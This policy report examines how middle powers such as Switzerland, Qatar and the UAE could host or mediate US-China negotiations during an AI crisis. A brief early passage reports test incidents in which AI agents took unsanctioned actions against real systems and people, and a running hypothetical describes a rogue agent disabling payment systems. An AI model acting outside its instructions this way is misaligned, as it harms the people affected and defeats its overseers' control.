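# Middle powers in AI crisis negotiations

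## What an AI crisis is and which states count as middle powers

The United States and China build most of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but an attack or accident involving one of those systems could do serious harm in any country. Governments would then have to work out what had happened, keep the two rivals from escalating and agree on some kind of restraint. Many writers use the term "middle powers" for states that cannot match either rival in AI, and these states may have a part in those efforts.

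In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues give nine examples of middle powers: Canada, Germany, India, the Netherlands, Qatar, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They say that crisis negotiations depend on such states for neutral venues, swing votes in international bodies and supply-chain chokepoints. A neutral venue is a place where rivals can meet because neither controls it and neither loses face by going there. A chokepoint is a product or service that has very few suppliers, or only one, and that nobody can replace quickly. The paper makes its claim about crisis negotiations in a single sentence and offers no case to support it.

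### Three kinds of AI crisis

An AI crisis is an event in which misuse of an AI system, its malfunction or a loss of control over it threatens serious harm across borders and requires governments to respond at once. Wilkinson and colleagues sort possible crises into three kinds, following the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment with contributors from over 30 countries.

Malicious use means deliberately using AI to cause harm. A small group might engineer a pathogen with AI and release it. In a malfunction, nobody intends the harm. An autonomous weapon could misidentify its target and set off a conflict between two states, for example. Systemic crises arise because whole societies rely on a few AI providers. If the major providers failed at the same time, the banks, hospitals and food distributors that depend on them could fail too.

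One kind of AI crisis can turn into another, as when a cyberattack sets off a market panic. In the first hours, a government may be unable to tell an attack from a malfunction. That uncertainty is dangerous because the government might mistake a malfunction for an attack and retaliate.

No publicly known AI incident has yet pushed governments into emergency talks of this sort, so most of the evidence comes from events that resemble such a crisis only in part. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Users abroad lost access much as they would in a systemic failure, although the cause was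 a government order rather than a breakdown.

A month later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and two leading developers each reported incidents closer to loss of control, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. These events show that agents can act outside their instructions, but they provide little evidence about how two hostile governments would behave afterwards.

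Tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis step by step, fill some of that gap. They are good at exposing practical problems, such as a ministry not knowing whom to call. They are less useful for predicting whether officials would stay calm in a real crisis, because players risk nothing by being reasonable in a game. The public record may also be incomplete, because governments keep their most sensitive contacts confidential. If a quiet exchange had already defused an AI incident, outsiders might not hear of it for years.

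### Why a crisis might make agreement possible

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding agreement on AI is close to impossible in ordinary times. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or to the training process. A severe and visible shock could change these positions. It would make doing nothing a worse option, weaken the actors who normally block action and temporarily concentrate authority in a few hands. The opportunity would be short, because attention would shift and established interests would regain their influence.

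Wilkinson and colleagues' historical evidence is mixed. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, states agreed to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tension had previously blocked, and they already had the International Atomic Energy Agency as a place to negotiate. The financial crisis of 2007–08 made the G20 the main forum for economic coordination and led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the response to the financial crisis to four conditions: all the major economies suffered at once, experts understood the cause, suitable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act fast.

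The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its cyber response afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. The paper cites COVID-19 as an example of outright failure. Despite the pandemic's scale and urgency, governments fought over its origin and whom to blame, and built little that would help with the next such threat.

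Three case studies and a few shorter examples can show that a crisis sometimes opens a window for negotiation, but not how often. An AI crisis might well look more like COVID-19 than like the 2008 financial crisis. If a model from one country harmed the other, the harm would be uneven from the start and the two would dispute its cause. The prospects for negotiation would be better if systems that both countries rely on failed at the same time.

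Preparation is the part that governments control. Negotiators had a complete draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerant gases, years before political conditions allowed countries to adopt it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues want similar drafts ready for AI. In the 2008 financial crisis, countries that were not part of the negotiations had the new rules imposed on them, which is also a warning for middle powers.

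### The stages of a crisis negotiation

Crisis negotiations are talks during or just after an AI crisis in which governments try to establish what happened, stop escalation and agree on restraint. They can usefully be divided into six stages. Wilkinson and colleagues cover most of these stages in separate recommendations on monitoring, attribution, confidential contacts and agreed limits, but they do not set out the sequence.

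In a hypothetical crisis, an AI agent running on rented servers in a third country starts to disable payment systems in a dozen states, and Washington and Beijing each suspect a model from the other side.

1. Detect. Somebody has to notice that a dozen separate failures have one cause. Private companies hold most of the information on how their models behave, and governments see little of it. A monitoring centre that several states share could spot the pattern sooner than any one of them.

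2. Attribute. Attribution means establishing who or what caused the incident, with evidence that others can accept. A finding from an American laboratory would carry little weight in Beijing, and the reverse is equally true. This is where a forensic facility in a third state could matter most.

3. Make contact. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis for this purpose. Where no direct line works, a third state can offer a venue or a backchannel, an unofficial or confidential line between governments. Its help counts as good offices if it only brings the rivals together, and as mediation if it also proposes terms.

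4. Verify claims. Each side will make statements that the other has no reason to believe, for instance that it has shut the agent down. China's objection to outside access bites hardest here. A third party might still be able to check narrower facts, such as server logs, without seeing anybody's model weights.

5. Agree on restraint. The governments might promise not to deploy a certain kind of agent, or not to retaliate. If the question goes to an international body, votes start to count. A state with a chokepoint could also make its supplies conditional on an agreement, though Brookings advises middle powers against using their positions in this way, since it would invite confrontation.

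6. Monitor. A promise is worth more if somebody can see whether both sides keep it. The facility that traced the cause could take on this work. Chips that report where and how their owners use them would help too, and the states that supply chipmakers could press for them, but the technology does not yet exist at scale.

Real events will not follow this order. An independent researcher halted WannaCry on the day it spread by buying a domain name, and the formal attribution to a group with links to North Korea came only later. Two nuclear-armed governments may likewise have to talk before either knows what has happened.

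### How far ahead the United States and China are

The American lead is clearest in compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. These October 2026 estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. They rest on customs records, which are an imperfect guide because smuggled chips may account for roughly a third of China's total through 2025, by Epoch's median estimate. The gap is also wide between individual sites. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

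The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. Every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI also found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include strong Chinese ones, were about four months behind the best closed models. A dangerous capability that appears first in an American laboratory may therefore be available in China, or to anyone with enough hardware, within a year, so restraint by one side alone would not hold for long.

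Spending is harder to compare. Brookings puts private AI investment in 2025 at nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a broader forecast that Chinese AI investment would reach $98 billion that year.

Every other country is far behind the United States and China. American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, according to figures in the Brookings study. South Korea, which is not among the nine states, produced eight. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In a crisis, even the US government would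 need those companies' cooperation, and a middle power would need it more.

### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations disagree about which states are middle powers. They have tried defining the term by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies and how states describe themselves. Writers on AI tend to mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this excludes countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the strictest rules for AI providers in their sample of twenty jurisdictions.

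One definition of an AI middle power is a state that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Because it hosts no frontier developer, it cannot regulate a model at the point of creation.

For the half about developers, Schwab and colleagues ask whether any developer headquartered in the jurisdiction had trained a general-purpose model using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France both fall short, which makes the two countries boundary cases. The highest estimate that Our World in Data reports is about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in the same database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute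 figure, so the test is less precise than the exact threshold suggests.

Seven of the nine states are in the sample, and Schwab and colleagues count all seven as middle powers. The other two, the Netherlands and Qatar, are not known to host a developer near the threshold. Britain's status is less certain. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, under the United Kingdom, although its parent company is American. By that listing, Britain hosts a frontier developer.

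The other half of the definition, influence over how companies use models, is weaker in practice than it sounds. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected are legally binding, and outside the European Union no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models. By that standard, Germany and the Netherlands have some legal influence through the EU, and the others have very little.

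Law is only one kind of asset in a crisis negotiation, though, so a looser definition fits better. A middle power is a state that cannot match the United States or China in AI but has something they need or must take into account. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) separates countries deep inside the supply chains for frontier AI from those that mainly feel the technology's effects. The Netherlands and Germany are in the first group.

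Other countries have influence because they haven't chosen a side. The Associated Press article *Everyone is hedging* (Fortune, 2026) calls them "swing countries" and says Kazakhstan, which takes investment from both the US and China, is in a precarious position. Kazakhstan has signed the US-led supply-chain pact Pax Silica and joined China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would treat membership in the Chinese organization as incompatible with Pax Silica, though the letter may never have been sent.

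Even on the looser definition, several of the nine fit awkwardly. India and Britain both have nuclear weapons. India also has the world's largest population, and Britain has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, so it could veto a resolution on a crisis in which it had a stake. Both are middle powers only in AI. Most rankings by size or military strength would put Singapore, Qatar and Switzerland among the small powers. That may matter less than it seems, because a state that threatens neither Washington nor Beijing could find it easier to bring both to talks.

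## Switzerland as a meeting place for the United States and China

Switzerland hosted the first official talks between the United States and China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The talks achieved little, and when the two governments returned to the subject in 2026, they met on each other's territory. Switzerland's usefulness in an AI crisis therefore depends on whether Washington and Beijing would want a third country's help once their relations had deteriorated.

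### The talks from 2023 to 2026

Official contact on AI began in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also agreed to restore military contacts, which China had broken off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed that year. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes this to a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into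 politics and trade. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives much the same account and adds that the Chinese officials wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

Both accounts come from Washington think tanks. A Chinese participant might say that the Americans refused to discuss the one AI policy that was hurting China, and China did protest against US restrictions in its public summary of the meeting. The venue was not the problem in either the think tanks' version or the Chinese one.

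In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a modest step because, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither government made its own policy conditional on the other's, and the two governments negotiated only the time and place of the announcement.

The AI dialogue then lapsed until Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A month before the visit, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos could find previously unknown software flaws. MacCarthy and Schonander see this announcement as the turning point. After the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

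American analysts disagree about the purpose of the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without bargaining and perhaps with a promise to contact each other when something urgent happens. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst they cite, thinks the dialogue could become a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider that too ambitious for now. In a crisis, their expert meetings would give each side a contact who understands the evidence but would probably have no authority to promise restraint.

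China's commerce ministry said the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That round took place in the United States. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) dates the discussion of an AI channel to Sunday 20 September. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (the Hong Kong Economic Journal) reported that Bessent told CNBC he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line. Bessent hoped to reach a common view of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control.

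Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington later that week. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and said it would next meet by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the November date and a channel for AI incidents. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. However, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

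A week before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The published results of the leaders' meeting on 19 November are vaguer. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering major military operations. These commitments differ, since a decision to strike a single vehicle would fall under the first but probably not the second. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026),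 Xi spoke only of coordinating against AI security risks and keeping AI under human control.

Neither account covers testing methods or whether the alert channel works yet. There seems to be no public report of a separate working session in November, so the September meeting remains the only confirmed session of the revived dialogue.

### How the two governments choose a venue

Trade talks offer more evidence than AI talks do, because there have been many more of them.

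| Date | Place | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi agree to talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Geneva | First official AI talks |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2025 | Geneva | Trade talks |
| June 2025 | London | Trade talks |
| July 2025 | Stockholm | Trade talks |
| September 2025 | Madrid | Trade talks |
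| October 2025 | Kuala Lumpur | Trade talks |
| March 2026 | Paris | Trade talks |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to reopen the AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | United States | Eighth round of trade talks, with the first session of the revived AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi endorse the dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi discuss human control of military AI |

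The trade negotiators did not insist on neutral hosts. Britain, Sweden, Spain and France all belong to NATO, the US-led military alliance. Among the third-country hosts of trade talks in the table, only Switzerland is permanently neutral, although Malaysia belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement. All of these hosts allowed the United States and China to meet without either side traveling to the other's country while the two were raising tariffs on each other.

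As relations improved, the United States and China had less need to meet in a third country. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, each time in China or the United States, and expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Officials held the first meeting of the two countries' new Board of Trade by video on 13 November.

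The two Geneva meetings also show how little a venue can do by itself. In May 2025, the trade delegations met at the residence of the Swiss ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva and agreed after two days to cut their tariffs on each other by 115 percentage points for 90 days. The AI delegations had met in the same city a year earlier and left with nothing to announce. Tariffs had almost stopped trade between the two countries, which put the trade negotiators under pressure, while the AI officials were under no comparable pressure.

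### What a host does

The American and Chinese ambassadors began talks in Geneva in August 1955, when their governments did not recognise each other. Within six weeks they agreed to let civilians return home. The talks moved to Warsaw in 1958 and continued until 1970, producing no other agreement like it but giving two hostile governments a regular place to talk.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of an AI agent disabling payment systems, Washington and Beijing have stopped talking.

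The Swiss foreign ministry would begin by privately asking each government whether it would come if the other did. Neither government would then have to ask first, which could look like weakness or an admission of guilt. If one refuses, nobody else needs to know. The ministry can also use these conversations to settle the agenda and the kinds of officials each side will send. Such conversations might have exposed the mismatch of May 2024 before the delegations travelled.

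Invitations would go to both sides at the same time and in the same terms. Delegates need visas and sometimes legal protection. A Chinese AI researcher might hesitate to visit a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States, as Switzerland does. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Swiss law allows the government to grant immunity to people attending an official conference, which would remove that worry.

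Switzerland deployed soldiers and restricted the airspace over Geneva to secure Biden's meeting with Vladimir Putin there in June 2021. In an AI crisis, the delegations would also worry about their communications, because the incident might have compromised ordinary networks. They would probably bring their own encrypted equipment and need rooms that their staff could check for listening devices.

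The host also has to be discreet. Switzerland would say only what both sides had approved, because delegates can test a concession more easily if it will not appear in the news that evening. Complete secrecy would be hard to sustain in this example, though, because people who could not make payments would expect their governments to explain what they were doing.

If the delegations refuse to sit together, the host can put them in separate rooms and carry messages between them. This is slow, but the go-between may notice when the two sides use the same words to mean different things. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, gives the example of Xi's call for AI that is "secure and controllable". Xi may mean protecting China's own technology industry and national security from foreign threats, while an American may hear a promise to protect users. A Swiss diplomat who knew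 both usages could ask the drafters which one they meant.

Switzerland can also carry messages between governments without hosting a meeting. It began representing US interests in Iran in 1980, after Washington and Tehran broke off relations. When an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Swiss diplomats carried messages between the two governments within hours. They could act that quickly because the arrangement was already in place and both sides had used it for decades. The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, so they have never needed Switzerland in this way, and no equivalent arrangement exists for them.

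All this counts as good offices. If Switzerland went on to mediate, it might propose that both governments suspend a certain kind of AI agent for 72 hours. It would then need technical experts to judge whether the suspension was feasible and verifiable. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have mediated between governments at war more recently, but that would not have given them the technical knowledge either.

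### The neutral states at Helsinki

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, often called the Helsinki process, is the most developed precedent for neutral states working between two superpowers. Starting in 1973, it brought together the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, 35 states in total. Its first major result was the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of political commitments on borders, security, trade and human rights.

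The neutral states Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland worked with non-aligned states such as Yugoslavia, Malta and Cyprus in what diplomats called the N+N group. Most of the drafting took place in Geneva, over almost two years. The group's diplomats coordinated working groups and wrote compromise language on disputed passages. This helped because Moscow saw proposals from Washington as American demands, and Washington saw Moscow's proposals as Soviet ones. Either side could accept wording from Austria or Finland without seeming to give way.

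The follow-up meeting in Madrid was a harder test. In December 1981, just as the neutral and non-aligned states were putting forward a draft of the closing document, Poland's communist government imposed martial law, and the talks nearly collapsed. Delegates suspended them in March 1982, resumed in November and eventually based the 1983 agreement on a revised version of that draft. The group could not make the superpowers agree, but it had a text ready when agreement became possible.

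They had less success with their own ideas. Switzerland's favourite proposal, a dispute settlement system that would have bound every participant, failed because the larger states did not want it.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation that trains officials and hosts discreet discussions, has argued for reviving a group of this kind. The superpowers would find it harder to pressure several states at once than a single host, and if one member lost the trust of either side, another could step in. Members could also divide the work, with one providing the rooms and another the technical staff.

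An AI crisis would differ from Helsinki in three large ways, however. First, the neutral states had seats at the Helsinki talks, and each could block a result because the conference decided by consensus. They have no seat in the US-China dialogue and could join only by invitation. Second, the Helsinki drafters had years, while negotiators in an AI incident might have only hours. Third, nobody could simply reassemble the old group. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, Yugoslavia has broken up, and Austria, Malta and Cyprus are now in the European Union. A new group would need members from outside Europe and would have to draft its compromises before a crisis.

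### Whether the rivals would use a backchannel

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) proposes policy backchannels, a lighter arrangement than a new group, that would open in an AI-related cyber crisis. It names Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as possible hosts and calls the backchannels essential if the US-China meetings stall. It does not explain who would run the channels or how messages would pass through them.

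Switzerland has long experience hosting negotiations and is more distant diplomatically from the United States than Britain is. Britain is a close American ally and intelligence partner, so China is unlikely to see it as neutral. Britain's main advantage is the technical reputation of its AI Security Institute, and Switzerland has nothing comparable.

US-China meetings were still continuing in late 2026, which makes a third-country channel look less necessary. Trump and Xi have met in each other's countries, and NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) records that they joined Putin in Shenzhen for the first summit of the United States, China and Russia. Trump and Xi can therefore presumably discuss an AI incident without Swiss help.

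But those meetings took place while relations were improving, and they depended heavily on two people. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. A serious AI incident could damage relations just as it created the need for talks. Kimmel lists several political crises that interrupted official contacts. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. Earlier pullbacks followed NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

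The best recent example is the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a visit to Beijing. Kimmel recounts that the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two governments had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said afterwards that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

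The new AI incident channel could fail in the same way. A hotline lets governments reach each other quickly and securely, but it cannot make them want to talk. Officials may leave a call unanswered because they have no instructions, do not yet know the facts, or worry that answering would look like giving in. The risk would be greater if the two governments never agreed on which AI incidents required a call, because neither would then be breaking a commitment by staying silent.

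The aftermath of the balloon incident is more encouraging for third countries. Two weeks after the United States shot the balloon down, Blinken had a tense meeting with China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi, at a security conference in Munich. The US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, then met Wang in Vienna in May and in Malta in September, and these talks helped prepare the Woodside summit in November. Austria and Malta had both belonged to the N+N group. The first official agreement to discuss AI thus came out of an effort to repair relations that relied partly on small European states, at a time when visits between capitals had become difficult.

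This supports Chatham House's suggestion, with two reservations. Two weeks was fast enough in the balloon incident but could be far too slow if an AI agent were spreading between servers. A government that ignores phone calls could also ignore a Swiss ambassador. But a third country can deliver a message without asking for an immediate answer, so the receiving government can take a few hours to consult and can reply without publicly taking the call.

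Switzerland would also have competitors, since Vienna and Malta hosted talks between the United States and China in 2023. Swiss neutrality is less secure than it used to be. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia. The Swiss government argues that neutrality law forbids military support for a side in a war but not economic sanctions. In August 2022, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral.

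China has not drawn the same conclusion. It sent delegations to Geneva in 2024 and 2025, well after the sanctions began, so the Russian objection matters little for talks between Washington and Beijing alone. It would matter more if the crisis involved a Russian group, as a cyber incident easily could, or if the European Union imposed broad sanctions on China and Switzerland had to decide whether to follow. The United States can also put pressure on Switzerland. It imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in August 2025 and agreed that November to cut it to 15%. Because Switzerland depends on both countries for trade, it has good reason to be even-handed, but it may also be slow to tell either of them something unwelcome.

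A Swiss backchannel would also need a topic. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety, to rate twelve possibilities. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of a productive official dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap between the groups fits the history of official talks. This suggests that a Swiss channel should begin with a narrow task, such as confirming whether an incident affects any nuclear system, and leave larger questions about AI development for later.

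Participants in unofficial dialogues could help staff such a channel. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, counts twelve unofficial expert dialogues between China and the West. The participants already know one another, and some have the technical knowledge that the Chinese delegation of 2024 apparently lacked. They cannot commit their governments, so officials would still have to join them before any promise meant much.

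### Geneva's AI meetings in 2026 and 2027

Switzerland has other occasions to bring the two governments together. In July 2026, Geneva hosted the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a tabletop exercise on an AI crisis. The UN General Assembly had created the Dialogue in August 2025 so that all member states could discuss AI, including the many that leading countries had left out of smaller meetings.

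The Dialogue is a poor place for crisis negotiation. Nearly 200 governments are entitled to attend, so nobody can speak in confidence in the main hall. The General Assembly also limited its scope to non-military uses of AI, which excludes the main subject on which Bessent reported agreement in Shenzhen. The United States and China also disagree about the UN's role. China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Its foreign ministry repeated that position when a reporter asked about the new bilateral dialogue, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The Trump administration told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. A Swiss backchannel closely tied to the UN might please Beijing but put off Washington.

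As host of the Geneva AI Summit, planned for 21 and 22 June 2027, Switzerland can shape the agenda and decide whom to invite, which it cannot do at a UN meeting. The summit will be the fifth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

The AI summits have not reliably produced agreement between the great powers. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain declined to. Such declarations are not binding even if every country signs. Side meetings may matter more, because senior officials and company executives will be in the same city for two days with an ordinary reason to be there. Swiss diplomats could use the months before the summit to ask each government practical questions, such as which official would take a call from Bern at three in the morning and what that official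 would be authorized to say.

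## Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as mediators and hosts of data centres

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have more recent experience than Switzerland of mediating between enemies in wartime. They host talks, as the Swiss do, but they also propose terms and press both sides to accept them. However, both have tied their AI plans to the United States. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit American data centres in the UAE, which may make it harder for the UAE to present itself as an outsider.

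### How the two states came to mediate

Qatar became known as a mediator in the 2000s. It helped broker a ceasefire between Yemen's government and Houthi rebels in 2007–08, and in 2008 it hosted the talks that settled a presidential crisis in Lebanon. Sansom Milton traces this history in a chapter of Deely's *Peace Mediation in an Era of Normative and Institutional Collapse* (2026) and attributes Qatar's role to gas exports, rulers who took part in the diplomacy themselves, and American protection. Qatar signed a defence agreement with the United States in 1992 and established Al Udeid Air Base, which American forces use, in 1996. That protection made it less risky for Qatar to keep in touch with groups that its neighbours distrusted.

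Milton works for the Doha research centre that published the book, and his account is friendly, but he records early complaints that Qatar had too few staff and neglected the causes of the conflicts it took on. He also writes that Qatar backed the protesters during the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010, and so became involved in conflicts it might otherwise have mediated. Four Arab states, including the UAE, blockaded it from 2017 to 2021. Mediation became a smaller part of its foreign policy until 2020, when the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha on the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan.

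The UAE's record is shorter and less public. *Peace Mediation in the Age of Geopolitical Contestation* (Ruohomäki, 2024) describes its style as discreet. Ruohomäki thinks all the Gulf mediators act largely out of economic interest, since they want to depend less on oil and gas and need stable trade routes for that. *Middle Powers in a Multipolar World* (Ali, 2025) adds that mediation makes Gulf governments useful to the great powers. Neither motive disqualifies a mediator, since Norway and Switzerland also gain influence from mediation.

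### Qatar and the war in Gaza

Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and took about 250 hostages. Israel went to war in Gaza. The two sides would not negotiate face to face, so Qatar, Egypt and the United States carried proposals between them. The first truce took effect on 24 November, nearly seven weeks after the attack, and Hamas released hostages in exchange for Palestinian prisoners.

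Qatar's main contribution was its contact with Hamas, which had kept a political office in Doha for over a decade. Qatari officials knew which Hamas leaders could make a decision and how to reach them, and Israel could send offers through Qatar without recognising the group. In the last days before the ceasefire of January 2025, the Israeli and Hamas delegations worked in the same building in Doha while mediators moved between them.

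For years before the war, Qatar paid, with Israel's approval, for fuel, salaries and aid to poor families in Gaza. This helped it build working contacts among Israeli security officials as well as in Hamas. The payments later became a liability, because critics in Israel and the United States accused Qatar of financing Hamas under cover of aid.

Qatar's guarantees were much weaker. Qatar, Egypt and the United States guaranteed the three-phase ceasefire of January 2025. Israel resumed its bombing in March, and Milton recounts that Qatar and Egypt had tried until the last days to save the agreement. Neither could impose consequences serious enough to deter Israel from fighting on. Of the three guarantors, only the United States had that kind of influence.

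The Gaza talks were also hard to keep secret. Qatar usually works out of public view, but news organisations covered the talks every day. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Majed Al-Ansari, spoke of the "political cost" of acting as a third party. In November 2024 Qatar temporarily suspended its efforts and said it would resume them when both sides were serious. A mediator that can withdraw has some leverage, though Qatar could use it only because Egypt and the United States were still involved.

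### The UAE and the prisoner exchanges

On 26 June 2026 Russia and Ukraine each released 160 prisoners of war. Russia's defence ministry said the UAE had mediated (The Moscow Times, *Russia and Ukraine Release 160 POWs Each*, 2026), so Emirati statements are not the only source for this claim. The news agency IANS counted this as the 76th exchange since 2022 (*Russia, Ukraine Swap 160 Prisoners Each*, 2026).

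By August the UAE had conducted 26 mediations between Russia and Ukraine, covering 7,997 captives, according to The National's *Russia and Ukraine exchange 206 prisoners after UAE mediation* (2026). Gulf News' *UAE mediation secures exchange of 540 Russia-Ukraine captives* (2026) gives a total of 8,537 captives by late October. The UAE has helped with roughly a third of the exchanges, and the two countries arranged the rest directly or through others.

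Here too, the mediator mainly provided contact between the two sides. The UAE never joined the Western sanctions on Russia, and it has maintained relations with Ukraine. Russia Herald's *Latest UAE mediation efforts succeed in exchange of 370 captives* reproduces a statement in which the UAE's foreign ministry credits the exchanges of captives to its ties with both governments. The ministry publishes the number of people released and thanks both sides, but it does not explain how they agree on the lists of names.

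Prisoner exchanges are designed in a way that makes them less dependent on guarantees than other agreements. In the June and October exchanges, Russia and Ukraine released the same number of people, and each government could check who had come home. If one side cheated, the other could refuse the next exchange. This has allowed the two countries to continue the exchanges for years while agreeing on little else.

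### What would help in an AI crisis

In the earlier example of an AI agent disabling payment systems, Washington and Beijing could talk directly, so they would need a go-between less than Israel and Hamas did. Qatar's contacts would be more useful if the agent were traced to an armed group, or to a government that the United States does not normally talk to. Qatar has carried messages between the United States and Iran, for example.

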